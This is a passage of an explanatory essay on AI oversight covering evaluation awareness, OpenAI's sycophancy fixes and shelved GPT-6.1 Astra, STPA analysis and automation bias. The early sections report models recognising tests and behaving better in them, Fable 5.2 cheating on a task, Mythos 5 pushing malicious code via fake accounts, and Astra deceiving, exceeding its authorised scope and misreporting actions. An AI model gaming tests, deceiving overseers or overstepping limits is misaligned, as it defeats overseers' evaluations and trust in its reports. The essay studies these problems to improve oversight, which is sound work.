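People had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous in a conversation about whether to stop taking medicine than in one about a poem. OpenAI's safety tests at the time focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though they also covered some questions about suicide and health.

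OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases, saying it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the figures look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests would give the company feedback it lacked, and the blocking rule would change how it responds to warnings it already has.

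### How often AI models recognise a test

OpenAI's tests in 2025 did not cover the behaviour that went wrong. Even a suitable test can fail to predict an AI model's behaviour in use if the model detects the test and acts differently.

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that oversight depends on were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the researchers expected. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技.

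An AI model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator examines each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

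The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests and measure different things, so neither corrects the other. Anthropic's figure is more worrying in one respect, because it concerns choices that awareness seems to have affected. But cheema points out that Anthropic's published assessment gives little idea of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer can't adjust its test results to allow for the effect.

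Evaluation awareness may also be most common in the tests where developers most need reliable results. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was highest in scenarios about matters such as resisting shutdown and highly autonomous work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models showed almost no evaluation awareness until recently but came close to the level of American models within a few months.

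More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) simulated work inside an AI company, and models did little better than chance at telling the simulations from real use. It tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much less capable than Mythos 5.2.

### Why awareness weakens a good result

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, ten of which would behave dangerously in use. Safe models always pass its test, and the test catches eight of the ten dangerous ones. Then 92 models pass and two of them are dangerous, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose the dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well in it, so that only one fails. Then 99 models pass and nine of them are dangerous. The risk after a pass is about 9%, so the developer has learned almost nothing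 from it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. After the experimenter added a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it. The experimenter calls these results very tentative, and because the task was artificial, even the 34% figure is not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats its users.

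A developer could try to compare runs in which the AI model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model suspects a test 96% of the time, only 20 of 500 runs will be without suspicion. Those 20 probably also differ from the rest in other ways, since something about them made the model less suspicious.

The same problem makes improvement hard to interpret. AISI and Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project during a test, and agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had examined. But they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). We would expect good behaviour in the test in either case.

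Anthropic still rates the risk of dangerous misbehaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Why awareness does not prove bad intent

Barrett and colleagues' third failure requires an AI model that recognises tests, has objectives of its own, and behaves well during tests so that it can pursue those objectives later, when it is less likely to get caught. None of the figures above proves that a model had such a plan. Many test scenarios are implausible, and a capable model may notice this as a person would. Anthropic's guidelines permit Claude to point out that it may be in a test, as long as it behaves as if the consequences could be real.

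A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may have no hidden aim. Anthropic's researchers found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that it was not malicious, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Similarly, a learner driver may take more care with an examiner in the car without intending to drive badly later. Even when the reason is harmless, the test still overstates how well the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

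Models that know they are being tested don't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often wrongly described the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

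In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the AI model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

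### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that because of bad test results it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken.

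These tests measured behaviour that matters directly to overseers, because an agent that misreports its actions damages their feedback as well as the work. OpenAI also gave the results more weight than it would have before the sycophancy update. In early 2025 it used its deception tests mostly to track progress and seldom to block a release. Poor deception results later helped to stop the launch of Astra, which was only weeks away, even though OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in areas such as software engineering and science.

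OpenAI may have been too cautious. If Hsu and Arnesen's finding also applies to Astra, the model might have behaved better in real use than in the tests. But a company that has been too strict can still release the model later, whereas it can't undo harm done by a model it has released.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Regulators in Europe can now evaluate such models themselves, but the first decision about Astra depended on OpenAI choosing the right tests, believing the results and giving up a planned launch. Another company with the same results could have decided differently.

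## Finding and correcting flawed process models

A company can test only for problems somebody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, promised tests for sycophancy only after it had released a flattering model to the public. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps people think of such problems in advance. Analysts list the actions that could be dangerous, ask what a sensible person would have to believe to take them, and work out what information would correct that belief. Correcting the belief is a separate task, and doing so does not always make people better overseers.

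### STPA in four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach the method in a handbook for engineers. Suppose a hospital applies it to an AI tool that checks head scans for brain bleeds and puts the most suspicious scans at the top of the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the order matters because a bleed can kill or disable a patient within hours.

The first step is to decide what the analysis should prevent. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, in this case a patient's death or brain damage from late treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. The hospital might choose the hazard that a scan showing a bleed waits unread for more than an hour. "The tool misses a bleed" would be a poor choice because it is only one cause of delay, and analysts who start from one cause easily overlook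 others, such as a shift with too few radiologists. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that somebody must read every scan showing a bleed within an hour.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The tool orders the list based on the images. The radiologist decides which scan to open, knowing only each unread scan's rank, arrival time and referring doctor's note. The head of radiology sets staffing and the rules for using the list, and hears about delays mostly through complaints.

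In the third step, the analysts ask how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. For the radiologist's decision to read a scan, the four kinds of unsafe control action might look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The radiologist leaves a scan unread when it shows a bleed |
| Wrong in the circumstances | The radiologist starts on a long routine scan while a patient with a bleed waits |
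| Too early or too late | The radiologist reads the scan when surgery can no longer help |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The radiologist finds one bleed, stops looking and misses another |

The fourth step is to explain why a competent person would do such a thing. In the case of the urgent scan left unread, the radiologist believes that a low rank means no bleed, which is true for most scans. But this patient once had brain surgery, and the tool gave the scan a low rank even though its maker had never tested it on such patients. On the list, this scan looks the same as one that the tool can judge well and finds clear, so the radiologist has no reason to treat it differently. The missing feedback is a notice that the tool was not tested on scans like this one.

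Because of that gap, the list must mark such scans "not assessed" and put them where they would have been without the tool.

A notice would not help when the tool misses a bleed on a familiar kind of scan, and the tool's ranking can make that patient wait longer than before. Suppose 12 scans arrive each hour, the radiologist reads 12 an hour, and ten are waiting. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a new scan waits 50 minutes. If the tool flags four of every 12 and the radiologist reads those first, only eight readings an hour remain for the rest. A scan with a missed bleed, behind ten other unflagged scans, then waits 75 minutes, which breaks the constraint. The hospital therefore needs a second requirement that no scan wait more than an hour, whatever its rank, which protects the patient even if the radiologist's belief stays false.

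Leveson and Thomas give a real example of a fault that better feedback could fix. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, though the same pedals survived in the aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software so that pilots can tell when they have stopped, rather than retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

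### Why people act on false beliefs

STPA originally gave analysts little help in explaining human behaviour. In a master's thesis at MIT, France (2017) added guidance for working out why an unsafe action may seem right to the person taking it. France applied the extended method to four versions of an automated parking system, with different levels of automation, to compare how they would affect the driver's behaviour. France and Thomas (2017) used it in *Engineering for Humans* to analyse the crash of Air France 447, an airliner that stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009.

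Harrington extended the approach from operators to managers and regulators. The thesis adopts a scheme with four kinds of explanation for an unsafe control action, which would apply to the hospital as follows:

| Explanation | Brain-bleed example |
|---|---|
| The feedback is right, but the controller still acts unsafely | The list marks the scan "not assessed", but the radiologist is busy and leaves it |
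| The feedback is inadequate | The list shows only a low rank |
| The controller acts safely, but the instruction does not get through | The radiologist passes the scan to a colleague, who never receives it |
| The instruction gets through, but the process does not respond | The radiologist reports a bleed, but the ward does not act on the report |

The hospital would need the new notice only in the second case. In the first, the radiologist already has it, so the hospital would need to look at workload or priorities instead.

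Harrington then wrote 113 prompts to help analysts without training in psychology find detailed causes. With one, the analyst checks whether the controller had an accurate model until the system changed. With another, the analyst checks whether the controller assumes two sources of information are independent when they share the same underlying data, the mistake Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

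Harrington tried the prompts on an earlier analysis of home medical tests. The unsafe control action was that the FDA acts too late against a manufacturer whose tests keep giving wrong results. The earlier analysis had produced six explanations, and the prompts led to 11 more. In one, patients discover tricks for getting the result they want, but the FDA has no feedback on how people use the tests and still assumes that they follow the instructions. In another, a doctor finds that a home test was wrong but has no duty to report it and may suspect that the patient misused it.

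The eleven extra explanations are promising, but Harrington says the comparison was not a rigorous validation. A second look at the same problem might produce new explanations even without the prompts. The method can also generate more material than anyone can use. Harrington's table lists 23 unsafe control actions for the FDA, and applying all 113 prompts to each would mean 2,599 questions about one controller.

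### Applications to AI systems

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes an analysis of a language-processing system at the Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation. The system reads managers' weekly reports, picks out bad news and looks for similar problems among different customers, such as a shortage of supplies at launch sites. People then review what it finds.

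In one of the 13 control loops the analysis covered, the chief engineer's office tells managers to report problems and tracks how many negative items come in. If few come in, the office may believe that little is going wrong when managers are leaving out bad news. The AI system cannot find a problem that nobody wrote down, so a better language model would not correct this belief.

Crombie and Byrne attribute 19 scenarios to flaws in a process model, 25 to inadequate feedback, and 39 to other causes of unsafe control actions, such as faulty control rules. These counts add up to 83, but their stated total is 69. Some scenarios may belong to more than one category, though Crombie and Byrne do not say so. The counts for their other scenarios, in which the controller's instruction fails or the process goes wrong by itself, match the stated total of 86 (23 + 33 + 30).

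Even correct totals would be weak evidence of how often flawed process models cause trouble. The analysts listed exactly three scenarios for each of the 13 loops, so the total of 39 reflects the form they filled in. The list of over 100 proposed remedies is more useful, and includes monitoring the data that goes into the system and checking that the training data suits the task.

AI agents inside the companies that build them are harder to study because outsiders cannot see how those companies supervise them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* models a generic company from public documents. In this model, a safety team oversees a software engineer and a coding agent. The engineer directs the agent, and both change the company's code.

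In one unsafe control action from this study, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has done something dangerous. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for a slow approval procedure, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. The study mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. With that delay, the team would have an accurate picture of what the agent was doing half an hour earlier, and an agent that ran one command every ten seconds would have run 180 more since then.

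The researchers also used two related methods, which revealed different problems. In the first, they checked published plans for gaps. They found that the companies' public documents name someone who can widen an AI model's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. In the second, they looked for problems that can arise while all the controls work normally. For example, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may check whether the code does what the agent intended without asking whether it should do that.

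The researchers had no operational data, so their findings don't establish that any company has these problems. They present the findings as candidates for companies to check. They also used a language model to draft possible causes and another copy of it to group them, and they warn that this may have skewed which causes they considered. The six false beliefs about AI models that Barrett and colleagues describe, also drawing on STPA, need the same checking against real systems.

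### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim in their STPA handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts studied a system that had already had an accident they didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the accident provides an answer that does not depend on the analysts' opinions. But the handbook supports the claim only with a footnote to talks at workshops on the method, and Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading developers and teachers.

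They also argue from theory that because STAMP covers accidents caused by broken parts as well as those caused by unsafe interactions, a method built on it, such as STPA, can find everything that a search for broken parts can. That may hold in principle, but a team with limited time may focus on interactions and miss a weak bolt. Sulaman and colleagues reported a similar result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), a case study of a car's collision avoidance system. STPA found more software errors, while failure modes and effects analysis, an older method that examines a system part by part, found more component failures.

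A longer list of causes is not necessarily better. If one team lists 100 causes and another lists 40, the extra 60 may be real dangers or events that could never happen. In a fair comparison, similar teams would spend the same number of hours on the same system, and researchers would count how many known faults each team found. Harrington proposes a trial like this for the 113 prompts, in which one group would use them and a similar group would work without them.

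The analyst's skill would affect the result of any such trial. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says that proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction and that a certificate requires meeting 25 criteria. Analysts can easily depart from the handbook. The Aerospace Corporation's analysis, for example, lists hidden malware in a language model and flaws in the model's logic as hazards, though under Leveson and Thomas's rules they are causes of hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that different analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards.

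It therefore makes sense to test the results of STPA on the real system. The hospital can check its analysts' guess about patients who have had brain surgery by running the tool on old scans from such patients, with and without bleeds, and counting the misses.

### Training drivers to expect the right things

Once analysts find a false belief, the obvious remedy is to tell people the truth. Russell and colleagues tested this with 96 drivers in a modified Infiniti whose steering assistance they could make more or less capable. Some drivers got training that described their car accurately, while the others' training overstated or understated what it could do. The drivers drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text, watch a video or just drive. Halfway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that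 had been hidden behind another.

Just before the surprise, drivers who had been told that the car was very capable had 3.1 times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.4). Neither the training nor the car's real ability significantly affected how soon the danger was over. That measure only roughly reflects the driver's response, because the cruise control could end the slow-vehicle event by itself.

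Accurate training also did not always make drivers more attentive. Among those with the more capable car, drivers whose training described it correctly looked away from the road 6.4 percentage points more than those whose training understated its abilities. Looking away more is a reasonable response to learning that the car is capable, but the driver of a partly automated car still has to watch the road, however well it steers. Knowing what happens when the car fails may therefore be more useful to drivers than knowing what it can usually do.

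The surprise itself made drivers more likely to hold the wheel, and afterwards they looked away from the road 3.2 percentage points less on average. Their ratings of how far they trusted the car did not change significantly. Victor and colleagues also found that drivers still crashed after half an hour of training on their car's limits. Together, these results suggest that organisations should measure what overseers do after training, because a quiz or trust questionnaire could miss a change in behaviour or detect a change that has no effect on behaviour.

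### Explanations and warnings

Developers often hope that users will spot an AI system's mistakes if the system shows the reasons for its answers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, and others also saw which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced those predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, predicted pneumonia because a patient was old.

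| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased AI, and that difference was not statistically significant. A highlighted area shows where the model found its evidence. To correct for the bias, a clinician must notice that the area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unsound and then make the diagnosis without it.

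A plain warning requires less effort from people. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the rest. The students had practised the task and could do it without help.

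In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The group that read about errors made fewer mistakes on the ten misleading samples than the uninformed group, but the difference was significant only on the last five. By then the uninformed students were following the AI more often, while the others had stayed cautious. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing errors over accuracy, but the group told about errors did not differ significantly from the group told about accuracy.

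Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. The uninformed group's average estimate was closest, at 22%, compared with 27% for those who had read about errors and 35% for those who had read about accuracy. Yet the uninformed group had made the most mistakes by following the AI. They had a good idea of its overall reliability but did not use what they could see in each picture to find its error boundary.

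In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make mistakes also helped. A third experiment added a group who worked without AI suggestions, and they made fewer errors than students who had both the AI and the warning. A warning may therefore reduce the harm from bad advice without removing it. The task was easy enough that the AI could add little, so the result does not show that people should work without AI when it can supply knowledge they lack.

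### Teaching people where a tool fails

People given a general warning learn that they should be careful, but not when. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an overseer worried enough by a warning to check every case would lose more than one who checked none. An overseer told which cases are risky would lose far less than either.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested this more specific kind of help by giving some of its 225 participants short descriptions of how well an AI did on particular kinds of case. The participants worked with the AI to detect fake reviews or to classify satellite images or pictures of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was better than they were, which a warning alone gives them no reason to do.

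People can also learn from examples. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar and colleagues had online workers practise on questions chosen to show where an AI system was strong and weak. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards, but some didn't draw them, so an organisation that trains overseers this way needs to check what each person has learned.

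Both approaches require someone to already know the error boundary. Before a hospital could warn its radiologists that the tool is unreliable for patients who have had brain surgery, someone would have to discover this, and the hospital would have to check again after each update.

### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation that does not yet know where an AI system fails can supervise it closely at first and relax the supervision as evidence builds up. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how Utah is trying this with a Nolla Health system that prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short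 list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

The first stage gives physicians direct feedback on ordinary cases, and they can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. It can reveal frequent mistakes, such as a treatment that is too strong for sensitive skin. Its power to reveal rare ones is a matter of arithmetic. If an error affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that it appears at least once among n patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

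| How often the error occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would make no errors in 100 prescriptions about one time in 20. The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. If the AI treats 200 patients a week and physicians check 20 of them, they would see an error that affects one patient in 1,000 about once a year.

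These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the physician recognises every error. Some acne treatments, for example, are unsuitable in pregnancy. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, a physician who sees only what she told the AI will make the same mistake as the AI. A bad skin reaction may appear weeks after the review. Physicians who have approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may also read the next one less carefully, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with commands.

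The early patients may also differ from later ones, and the AI may change. An update after the 500th patient could introduce errors when physicians are reviewing only a sample. A safer rule would require full review again after any update that could affect prescriptions or any change in who can use the service.

Besides reviewing more patients, physicians can find rare errors by choosing which patients to review. Suppose one patient in 100 belongs to a group for whom the AI is wrong 30% of the time. Across all patients, this error occurs in 0.3% of cases, so there is a 74% chance that the first 100 patients include no such error. If physicians instead reviewed 20 patients from that group, they would almost certainly see at least one. Someone has to suspect the group first, and STPA can help with that, as it did when the hospital's analysts asked which patients the maker had left out of its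 tests.

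## Process models compared with automation bias

Warnings and training have had mixed results with overseers, perhaps because false beliefs don't cause every failure. A radiologist may know that a tool misses some bleeds and still barely look at a scan it ranked low. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1990s as automation bias, the main rival explanation for failures that seem to come from a flawed process model.

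### The evidence for automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias after accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on their flight computers. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe the bias as a mental shortcut in which operators act on the machine's suggestion without looking for other evidence.

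In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simple flight simulation and watched a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do about it. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally missed an event. Students without the aid responded to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for students who had it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

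Everyone had the same gauges, so missing information can't explain the difference. If anything, the students with the aid had more information than the others, but they did worse.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. When a false message reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two thirds of them later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared.

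Research on complacency looks at people who monitor automation while doing something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program watched the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept rising and falling. They missed few failures when watching the gauges was their only job.

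Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They explained both mainly by attention. Operators with several tasks shift attention away from the one a machine seems to be doing well, and nothing discourages this as long as the machine works. The review found both effects in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

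Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 more recent studies and found that over-reliance on AI also depended on what people knew about AI, how experienced they were in their profession and how hard the advice was to verify. Explanations that were misleading or too technical could make over-reliance worse. Several of these factors concern the overseer's knowledge, so the newer research on automation bias already overlaps with the process-model account.

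Even the experiment with the engine gauges fits both accounts. Participants whose program was steadily reliable may have stopped looking at the gauges, or they may have concluded from experience that the program rarely failed. The effect of the extra tasks is harder to explain by belief alone, because managing fuel gave participants no information about the program.

### Is complacency only a label?

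In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that complacency is a poor explanation for three reasons. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure, no observation could prove it wrong, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on guesses about states of mind and to study how people perform.

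A 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, lends some support to their first charge. An American Airlines crew flew into a mountain after their flight computer had turned the aircraft towards the wrong radio beacon. The official report listed the crew's "lack of situational awareness" among the causes. Situational awareness means knowing what is going on around you, so this finding adds little to the fact that the pilots didn't know where they were. Leveson points to two facts that explain more, though the report classed them only as contributing factors. When the crew selected a direct route, the computer removed the points in between from their display. It also used different names from those on the printed charts. A jury later assigned 25% of the responsibility to the companies that supplied the computer and its data.

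Dekker repeated the complaint in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, where he calls Parasuraman and Manzey's model circular. An investigator can say that a crew lost awareness because they were complacent, and then cite the lost awareness as proof of the complacency. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, accepts that situation awareness would be a useless concept if it meant a part inside a person that can break. It proposes treating awareness as something that a whole system of people and equipment can lose.

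Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the general charge in 2008. They defended the related concepts of situational awareness, mental workload and trust in automation by citing a large body of experiments in which researchers had defined and measured each one. The engine-gauge experiment supports them, since it could have shown no difference between steady and changing reliability. There is also at least one detailed theory of complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model that reproduces several of the main findings, including the effects of changing reliability and of periodically returning control to the operator.

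The experiments make it harder to call complacency unfalsifiable in the laboratory. But they don't help an accident investigator test whether complacency explains a single crash, even if it seems to, because the investigator has no comparison group.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki asked for a stricter test of complacency. They wrote in a 2000 paper, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Even an ideal monitor will miss some signals, because nobody can look everywhere at once. In Moray and Inagaki's view, operators are complacent only if they look less often than they ideally should.

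Suppose that each fault shows on a screen for 20 seconds, so an overseer who looks every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour, will catch them all. Each look takes 1 point from the overseer's other work, and each missed fault loses 500 points. If there is one fault an hour, looking this often loses 180 points and saves 500, so it is worthwhile. If there is one fault every ten hours, it still loses 180 points an hour but saves an average of only 50. The best policy is then never to look, and an overseer who follows it will miss every fault without being complacent.

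*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. The best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The same can happen in the example above, where looking every 20 seconds is best whether there is one fault an hour or two. When the researchers applied their standard to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with steady, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. This is better evidence of a monitoring problem than a missed signal is, because the standard takes account of people's other work.

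### Four ways to approve a dangerous command

Overseers can fail in at least four ways, and neither flawed process models nor automation bias explains them all. For example, a developer might approve a coding agent's request to delete a folder named "build" that contains the only copy of some customer invoices.

| What went wrong | In the example | Better explanation | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
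| The information was absent | The prompt shows only the command | Process model | Show the folder's contents |
| It was available, but the overseer didn't look | The contents are one click away | Automation bias, or a belief that looking is pointless | Fewer prompts, reminders, accountability |
| The overseer saw it but misread it | The developer takes the invoices for test data | Process model | Clearer labels, training on similar cases |
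| The overseer understood it but didn't act | The developer notices the problem, but a manager wants the job finished | Neither | More time, authority to refuse |

Automation bias can't explain cases in which the developer had no information to check. The FAA officials who never heard about the more powerful MCAS were in this position, and a reminder to be vigilant would not have given them the missing information.

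Automation bias explains an error better than a flawed process model does when the evidence is on the screen and nobody looks at it, as with the students and their gauges. But a false belief may be the reason nobody looks. A developer who thinks agents delete only files they can recreate has no reason to open the folder. To tell which explanation applies, an investigator would need to know what the developer believed before the prompt appeared.

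People can also look carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that over-reliance on AI is often base-rate neglect, in which people judge evidence without considering how common the condition is. Suppose ten patients in 1,000 have a disease, and a tool flags 90% of them and 10% of the healthy patients. It will flag nine sick patients and 99 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has about an 8% chance of having the disease. A doctor who knows that the tool "catches 90% of cases" may think the chance is 90%. A reminder to pay attention would not help, because the doctor has already read the information and thought about it.

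Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that asks users for their own estimate first, then shows the AI's suggestion with its reliability and calculates the combined probability. Users can move a slider to see how much their first estimate affects the result. This might help users account for base rates. They could still count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did, unless the calculation also allowed for overlap between their evidence and the AI's.

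Overseers who understand a danger but don't act may lack the authority to do so. Leveson describes aircraft carriers on which even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This works because the sailor can only order the safer course, and the pilot then goes round again in fairly empty sky. At busy city airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The safety of stopping an AI agent also depends on what it is doing. Stopping an agent that is drafting a report is safe, but stopping one halfway through moving a database may cause damage, so someone has to design a safe way to stop the agent before giving people a stop button.

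### Where the two accounts predict different results

Prompting overseers to pay attention should help those who are inattentive, while misinformed overseers should do better when they learn something new about where the AI fails.

| Change | Inattentive overseer | Misinformed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to watch | Catches more errors | Watches more but catches few more errors |
| Having to answer for the results | Catches more errors | Little change |
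| Fewer competing tasks | Catches more errors | Little change |
| Facts about which cases go wrong | Little change | Catches more errors |

Victor and colleagues' experiment with Volvo drivers is the closest thing to a direct test. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still crashed, many while looking straight at the obstacle. The researchers concluded that supervising a car requires understanding the need to act as well as watching the road. They recommend that makers build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still in charge.

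Defenders of the automation bias explanation can reply that people sometimes look at a thing without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey's theory allows for this, so eye-tracking alone can't rule out inattention. The mammogram readers in Chen's study, for example, looked at the missed cancers almost as much as before, but they may not have noticed the signs.

The reply works less well for the Volvo drivers. Those who trusted the car looked surprised about as early as those who didn't trust it, so they had probably noticed something, but they waited longer before steering. That suggests the two groups expected different things from the car.

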